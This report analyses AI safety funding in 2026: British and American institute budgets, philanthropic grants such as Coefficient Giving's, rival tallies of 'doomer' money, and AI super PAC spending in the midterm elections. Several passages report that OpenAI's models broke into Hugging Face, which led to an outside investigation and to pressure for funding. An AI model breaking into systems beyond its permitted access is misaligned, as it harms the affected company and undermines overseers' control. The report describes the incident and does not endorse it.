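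Trump also officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence" and backed building more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Campaigners who fear extinction have long used that term for what they want to ban, but Trump used it to promote the industry, two weeks after rejecting Amodei's call to slow AI. A researcher who took the word "superintelligence" in official documents as a sign of a catastrophe frame would therefore misread this episode.

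In early October, Trump announced a federal Super Intelligence Force (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). It began work in mid-October on a 120-day timetable that runs into early 2027, and it told AI laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Incident reports cover what went wrong with a model, so they cannot replace compute reporting.

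The commitments differ greatly in how firmly money stands behind them.

| Commitment | Money | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, 2025 settlement | £240 million | British taxpayers |
| AI Security Institute, 2026 Budget | £120 million | British taxpayers |
| British AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million, plus up to £200 million in credits for using AI models | Taxpayers, with OpenAI and Anthropic supplying the credits |
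| CAISI, 2026 | Up to $10 million | American taxpayers |
| CAISI, 2027 | $27 million requested | American taxpayers, if Congress agrees |
| White House Accord | No public sum announced | The companies, for their own controls and audits |
| Super Intelligence Force | No public sum announced | Unclear |

The credits cost the companies less than their face value, because running a model costs its owner less than customers pay to use it. The accord could still lead to more spending than CAISI's entire budget if the six companies hired serious outside auditors, but nothing requires them to spend a particular amount.

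### Other reasons why the money changed

A change of government explains the American changes in language well, since Trump took office in January 2025 and Lutnick renamed the institute in June. It explains the British changes less well. A Conservative government founded the British institute, a Labour government renamed it seven months after winning an election, and a new Labour prime minister and chancellor then increased its budget. The two countries' decisions may also have been connected. Kyle announced the British institute's new name three days after Vance's speech in Paris, and British ministers had reasons to stay on good terms with Washington.

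Security incidents are a better explanation for the British increase of October 2026. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. On 4 September the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what rules covered reporting such incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the new money to these concerns and says that incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic had put governments under pressure to regulate. The chancellor could fund testing straight away, without the new legal duties that the committee had raised.

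More capable models give a testing body more to do, whatever ministers call it. In his letter, Kyle cited a clear rise over 18 months in the abilities most relevant to national security, and NIST based its 2027 request partly on "rapidly expanding demands" on CAISI. This explanation applies to both countries and fits the timing of both increases. The effect of growing capability is also hard to separate from that of the incidents, because weaker models could not have broken into another company.

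General budget cuts are the explanation that fits the evidence worst. Trump proposed to cut most of NIST but exempted AI. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the government faces an average of £14 billion a year in extra debt interest, yet the institute still gained funding. Its parent department, DSIT, reports that it had also sought £242 million more for day-to-day spending in 2026–27, mainly for digital services. The institute was therefore not growing at the expense of a shrinking department.

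Drafts of budget bids could help separate the effect of the incidents from that of stronger models, but departments seldom publish them. If the British institute had already asked for an extra £120 million before July 2026, the Hugging Face break-in may only have helped get the request approved. If officials first suggested the sum in August, the incident probably mattered more. Figures for each institute's spending by topic would be just as useful. Without them, nobody can say how much money moved from work on bias to work on biological risks.

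Funding can also affect the language ministers hear. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to control it. Burnham now wants countries to ratify a deal on global rules at the G20 summit in Manchester (BriefTea's *Burnham pushes 2027 AI safety deal after DWP cyber attack*). The letter came a month after the Budget, so it can't have caused the October increase. But a government that employs more than 100 technical staff to look for dangers in AI will probably receive more warnings about them, and those warnings may influence the next budget.

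## What private donors and election spenders pay for

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $352 million to AI safety. That is 35 times the maximum Congress allowed CAISI, the federal testing centre, for the whole year. Private spending is harder to total than a public budget because donors use different categories and a "commitment" may consist of cash, free use of a product or unsold shares.

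### Coefficient Giving and technical research

The organisation's own totals appear in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million in part of the year |

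Fieldbuilding means bringing more people and organisations into the work. If the forecast for 2026 is right, the AI total will have grown about sixfold in two years. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* (2026) repeats an older outside count that put the organisation's AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024 at $336 million, about 12% of everything it gave away.

Coefficient Giving's largest technical safety grant so far went to Resolution, a non-profit that began work in June 2026. Resolution studies alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and uses AI to speed up the mathematical part of the research. Resolution reports that $108 million of the $160 million headline figure is the base grant. The other $52 million depends on how well it recruits and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving was the only funder at first, and confirmed the grant six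 weeks after the two organisations first spoke. Pirate Wires (2026) puts the full sum at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it started as a non-profit.

The grant doesn't pay for compulsory evaluations, liability or compute reporting. Evaluators may eventually learn from alignment research what to test for, but the research doesn't require companies to do anything. A donor can therefore fully accept a warning of catastrophe and respond by funding science, while the people who issued the warning are asking Congress for laws.

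Some grants come closer to funding evaluations. Redwood Research is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its models broke into Hugging Face. A researcher sorting grants by purpose would probably classify the grant as technical research, although it helped make an independent investigation possible.

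Spending on policy work is harder to measure. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance closed in January 2026, and the organisation expected its governance giving to keep growing that year. It also planned for staff to look for gaps themselves rather than wait for applications. The announcement gave no total, so readers can't tell from it how much went to people designing testing rules and how much to people working on liability or compute reporting.

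### Cash, credits and grants for present harms

Companies and their foundations also fund safety work. OpenAI has pledged $1 billion of subsidised access to its models for cyberdefence. This is a discount and, like the credits for Britain's biosecurity laboratory, costs the company less than its face value. OpenAI has also pledged $2 million for child-safety research, which researchers can spend on salaries, unlike model access. It also gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, which funds independent research, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

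The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, separately plans to invest at least $1 billion within a year in jobs, curing diseases, "AI resilience" and other programmes, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). The People-First fund gave $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 American community groups in December 2025, an average of about $195,000 each. It then added $9.5 million, and the foundation promised another $50 million for 2026. The fund gives cash, but much of it helps organisations use AI, which fits an opportunity frame better than a present-harm one.

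Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations including MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla, is closer to a funder of work on AI's present harms. In October 2025 it announced that its members would spend $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, on AI's effects on democracy, education, work, culture and security. The foundations might have given some of that money anyway.

| Purpose | Who pays, and for what | Amount | Form |
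|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | $108 million, plus up to $52 million | Cash, partly conditional |
| Technical research | OpenAI, to The Alignment Project | $7.5 million | Cash |
| Research and outside investigation | Coefficient Giving, to Redwood Research | $36 million | Cash |
| Evaluations of a present harm | Anthropic, for research on users' wellbeing | $5 million | Cash |
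| Public information | A non-profit close to the safety movement, for journalism on AI | $10 million | Cash |
| Work on present harms | Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Planned grants |
| Work on present harms | OpenAI, for child-safety research | $2 million | Research money |
| Cyberdefence | OpenAI | $1 billion | Subsidised access |

Anthropic offers $5 million to independent researchers who study how AI affects the people who use it, so not all money for evaluations goes to tests for weapons or loss of control. Its pledge for the Claude Corps programme combines cash with credits. The company pays the participants and gives at least 400 host organisations a $10,000 grant each plus free use of its model, Fortune (2026) reports. The grants come to about $4 million, and the value of the rest depends on how one prices the credits.

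### Two counts of "doomer" money

David Sacks used Nirit Weiss-Blatt's earlier count of more than $1 billion in funding in his attack on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In October 2026, Weiss-Blatt published a new map totalling $2.879 billion. About 71% of that, or roughly $2.04 billion, comes from Coefficient Giving. The total mixes past grants, transfers between organisations and projections of future spending.

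The outside count of $336 million up to 2024 and Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million for 2025 add up to $687 million, which leaves about $1.36 billion of the organisation's share unexplained. Money expected for 2026 would cover most of that gap, though some of it was still a forecast in October. Policy grants, which the 2025 figure may leave out, could cover more. This comparison is rough because the sources define AI safety differently. It shows only that a large part of the map's total probably depends on very recent or expected money, and grants made in 2026 can't have affected public opinion in 2024.

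Adding up grants can also count the same money twice when a recipient passes some of it on. Resolution plans to give a small part of its grant to other researchers. If it gave them $5 million, someone adding up every grant on a map would count that as well as Coefficient Giving's $160 million. The total would be $165 million, although donors had committed only $160 million, of which $108 million was firm. Double counting can also happen when several donors fund the same recipient. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's backers. Anyone who added FAR.AI's $30 million to the donors' own totals would count it twice.

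A rival count from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, is about twice as large as Weiss-Blatt's. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a *New York Post* report on the count, which says a network centred on Coefficient Giving has already spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged $37.8 billion more. According to the report, about $611 million of donations went to candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations. That would be around a tenth of the $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy calls the presentation deceptive.

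Coefficient Giving also spends heavily on causes other than AI risk. It promised $4.5 billion over three years to global health programmes, including $2 billion for malaria (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Labelling all of its giving "doomer money" would therefore include spending on mosquito nets. When it was still called Open Philanthropy, it answered Weiss-Blatt's earlier count by saying that it supported non-partisan work, but it doesn't appear to have published a reply to the October map.

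The donors still have influence. If one organisation supplies about 71% of a field's money, its views on which dangers matter will affect which projects survive, whether the true total is $1 billion or $3 billion.

### Whether catastrophe grants took money from present harms

If the distraction hypothesis is right and donors have a fixed budget for AI, grants for work on bias, jobs or child safety should fall as grants for work on catastrophic risk rise. The rise in catastrophic-risk grants is well documented, but nobody appears to have published comparable figures over time for work on present harms, so it isn't known whether those grants fell.

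The donors overlap too little to be sharing one fixed budget. Coefficient Giving was not one of the ten foundations that launched Humanity AI, and its spending can't have cut their funds because they were never going to receive money from it. Its budget is not fixed either, since it increased its commitments to both health and AI in the same year. This is weak evidence about funding for work on AI's present harms, because malaria is a different cause, but it counts against the idea that every dollar for one danger must come from another.

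Anthropic's spending fits the hypothesis less well. Few companies warn more loudly about catastrophe than Anthropic, yet *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that it has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on employment. That is more than Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. Even if Anthropic has commercial reasons to calm people who fear for their jobs, the money would still go to a present harm.

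A cause's share of funding can fall even if the amount it receives does not. Suppose grants for work on AI's present harms had stayed at $100 million a year, about Humanity AI's planned average, while Coefficient Giving's AI safety total grew from $168 million to $1 billion. Their share of the combined money would have fallen from 37% to 9%. That may worry critics who care about influence, but someone running a legal clinic for people wrongly accused by software would care more about the amount.

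Grants for work on catastrophic AI risk could also draw people, rather than money, away from other safety work. Resolution advertises pay "well above nonprofit and academic norms", which a university group that studies bias can't match. But Resolution mainly wants theorists and machine-learning researchers, so it may compete for staff more with other technical groups than with groups that employ lawyers or social scientists. Measuring the effect would require tracking where its recruits came from and what happened to the work they left.

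A proper test would collect ten years of grants from perhaps 50 large foundations and have two people who don't know the hypothesis sort each grant by purpose. If the same foundations cut their present-harm grants after starting to fund catastrophe work, that would support the hypothesis. If different foundations funded the two kinds of work, spending on both could rise.

### Donors who pay for the message

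If warnings of catastrophe become more common while grants for preventing it increase, the warnings may have persuaded donors to give. Alternatively, donors who were already afraid may have paid for the warnings, which would be a case of what researchers call reverse causation.

Some donors pay for messages about AI. AIGSI, a campaign group, asks donors to fund targeted advertising and a chatbot that explains why AI might kill everyone. It reports that users moved on average nearly halfway towards "Completely changed my mind" on its scale. These users chose to talk to the chatbot and rated themselves, so the result may overstate how much it would change the public's views. A non-profit close to the safety movement is spending $10 million on coverage of AI (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Funding journalism increases coverage of a subject the donor considers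 important, but it doesn't give the donor control over what the journalists write.

Funders also write warnings. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for people to start new safety projects, opens with "The world is not ready for transformative AI." Applicants know which danger the funder has in mind and have a reason to describe their projects in those terms. If nearly all of them use a catastrophe frame, a later study of successful applications might find that those with that frame received the most money, even if the funder had chosen them entirely on technical merit.

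The same problem affects hopeful messages. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI, each gave $25 million to a political group that promotes light regulation. They did not need an advertisement about AI's benefits to persuade them.

Events can also lead to both more warnings and more grants. The Hugging Face incident gave campaigners a new story in the summer of 2026, and Coefficient Giving then gave an unusually large amount in August. But its AI safety giving had already doubled in 2025. Another explanation for the increase is that funders expect more money to become available. Reid writes that Coefficient Giving is speeding up its health grants partly because it expects many more donors soon and wants good projects ready for them. EA Funds, which is launching a fund for work on transformative AI, thinks a similar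 surge makes sense for that work.

Randomised fundraising appeals could separate these explanations. A charity would send half its potential donors an appeal about extinction and the other half an appeal about fraud or lost jobs, and ask both groups for money to fund evaluations. Small donors would be easy to study this way. The people who decide where hundreds of millions go are too few for a randomised trial, so historians with access to their correspondence may learn more about them than experimenters.

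### What AI shares could add

Much of the new money will probably come from people who own shares in AI companies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan notes that this modelled projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) reports that Anthropic had done so by late November. If 2.5% of Berger's figure went to AI safety, that money would match Coefficient Giving's entire AI safety portfolio for 2026.

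Anthropic announced in October that it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. The stake would be worth $100 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion. But Olson reports that Anthropic plans to keep much of its safety and interpretability research inside the company and use the fund for other kinds of giving. Anthropic named work on AI's effect on jobs as one possible use. The pledge could therefore shift private money towards addressing a present harm, even though Anthropic is known for warning of catastrophe. The company has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

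Anthropic's seven co-founders have personally pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and several have close ties to effective altruism, as do many donors who focus on catastrophic risk. Olson estimates that the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI is worth about $130 billion, but the foundation's announced priorities lean towards health and jobs. The two companies' wealth may therefore not all fund the same kind of safety work.

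The wealth of donors who hold AI shares also rises and falls with the value of AI companies. Chen asks what would happen if leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. Anthropic's $100 billion stake would then be worth $20 billion, and Chen suspects that older safety donors such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn are heavily exposed as well. One commenter on Chen's questions thought this might not matter, because a crash would suggest slower progress and less urgent danger. But evaluations of models already in use would still need funding.

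Stan raises a related concern, that independent scrutiny of AI companies comes to depend on what those companies are worth. A donor who owns shares in them may hesitate to support a liability rule that could halve the money available for research, even if the donor has no wish to protect share prices. No evidence shows that this has happened. If it did, evaluators would have a reason to prefer a common industry fund or public money to gifts from shareholders.

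### The groups that spent on the 2026 elections

Election spending is the private money most directly aimed at legislators. Most of it went through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates they help.

| Group | Main backers | What it wants | General election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Light national rules that override state laws | Lost its three most competitive races; won mostly safe seats |
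| Public First | Anthropic staff, including Dario Amodei | Binding safeguards on leading AI companies | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | To make the industry's political money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they targeted lost |

Kovacevich, a technology lobbyist quoted in Fortune (2026), sees Leading the Future as a direct response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. Leading the Future then prompted donations from the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, said in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) that he began giving because the group seemed ready to punish any politician who spoke up. Its spending may have persuaded donors like Eliosoff more than any description of AI did.

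The group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million promised. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by mid-October 2026 it had spent $28.4 million, less than a third of the promised amount, and that Brockman had withdrawn a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI staff protested.

Gage counts $72.3 million spent by AI-focused super PACs by 6 November, with $44.4 million from groups favouring regulation and $27.9 million from industry-aligned groups. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats. Curi's figure for the pro-safety side is $48 million, which includes gifts from individuals. Gage also reports two figures for industry support of Darline Graham's Senate campaign in South Carolina, $3.2 million from federal records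 and $4.8 million from press reports.

Anthropic also gave $40 million to a non-profit linked to Public First. That money does not belong in the election total because, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the company stipulated that it could not be used on elections.

No super PAC represented the AI ethics researchers and campaigners who focus on bias and discrimination. Gage describes them as influential but without political spending. Their framing therefore lacked whatever advantage election money may give with legislators.

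### What the advertisements talked about

Many election advertisements funded by the AI industry didn't mention AI. In Texas, a group in the Leading the Future network ran an advertisement praising the Republican Chris Gober as a "Trump conservative". KION reports that the closest it came to mentioning AI was a phrase about promoting American technology investment in the race with China. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that other advertisements there didn't mention AI either.

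In New York, the network attacked Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Its advertisements accused him of building technology for immigration enforcement while he worked at the software company Palantir, City & State (2026) reports. Bores has said that he never worked on the immigration enforcement contract. His allies at Public First responded with an advertisement about "right-wing billionaires" who thought they could buy a seat, according to NBC News. The groups presumably focused on immigration and wealth, rather than the risk of extinction from AI, because they expected those subjects to win votes.

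Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found that candidates' own campaigns ran advertisements critical of the technology industry in 136 races for Congress and governor. The advertisements came from 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones, and most often blamed data centres for higher bills or accused Washington of doing favours for large technology firms. A few warned of AI's dangers or called for child protection. By some estimates, the advertisements cost $60 million.

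Tech Oversight campaigns against the power of technology companies and chose search terms that fit that cause, such as "data center", "big tech" and "kids online", but not "extinction" or "artificial intelligence". The study could therefore have missed advertisements that warned only about machines escaping control. It shows that complaints about costs and corruption were common, but not how rare warnings of catastrophe were.

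*Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) describes a late $4 million purchase of advertisements about AI in four swing districts. Democrats regarded the purchase as a test, but it can't serve as an experiment because the districts were chosen for being close and nobody knows how they would have voted without the advertisements.

### Regulation won support, but no single measure did

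A candidate's party seems to have mattered more to the results than their position on AI. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so nearly any group that opposed Republicans could claim success. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together are said to have defeated all 11 of their targets, but both lists include the Republican senator Jon Husted, so they targeted ten people, only one of them a Democrat. Public First supported both parties, and its results followed the national swing.

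Success rates are even less useful when groups back likely winners. By mid-2026, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries, and Bores was the only Public First candidate who had lost, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website. The two groups, which have opposite aims, could both claim that voters agreed with them. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with the cryptocurrency group Fairshake, whose candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

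The source of a candidate's money is a poor guide to how that candidate would vote on evaluations. The two largest AI networks spent $21.3 million on the Bores race, or 42% of their spending on primaries, by Sledge's count. Bores lost narrowly to Micah Lasher. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a halt to data-centre construction. Leading the Future defeated Bores, but the winner held much the same position. It later spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored an AI "kill switch" bill, according to Hashim and Irwin. In Florida, a Democrat it supported beat a Republican backed by Public First.

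Voters were clearer about data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Those votes were about land, electricity and water, not whether companies should report training runs. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but that group would include both people angry about power bills and people afraid of extinction.

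One prominent candidate did use a catastrophe frame. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called AI "the existential crisis of our time," wanted to ban superintelligence, and beat his Republican opponent. The warning evidently didn't prevent his win, but it was a very good year for Democrats, so the result can't show that the warning helped him. Support for a ban also doesn't imply support for testing.

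Donors who spoke to Curi said they gave mainly because they feared industry money would frighten candidates into silence, not because of party or specific policy positions. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, told NOTUS that he wanted politicians to feel safe raising the subject at all. Members of Congress who take office in January with this help have not promised to support evaluations over liability, or either over compute reporting.
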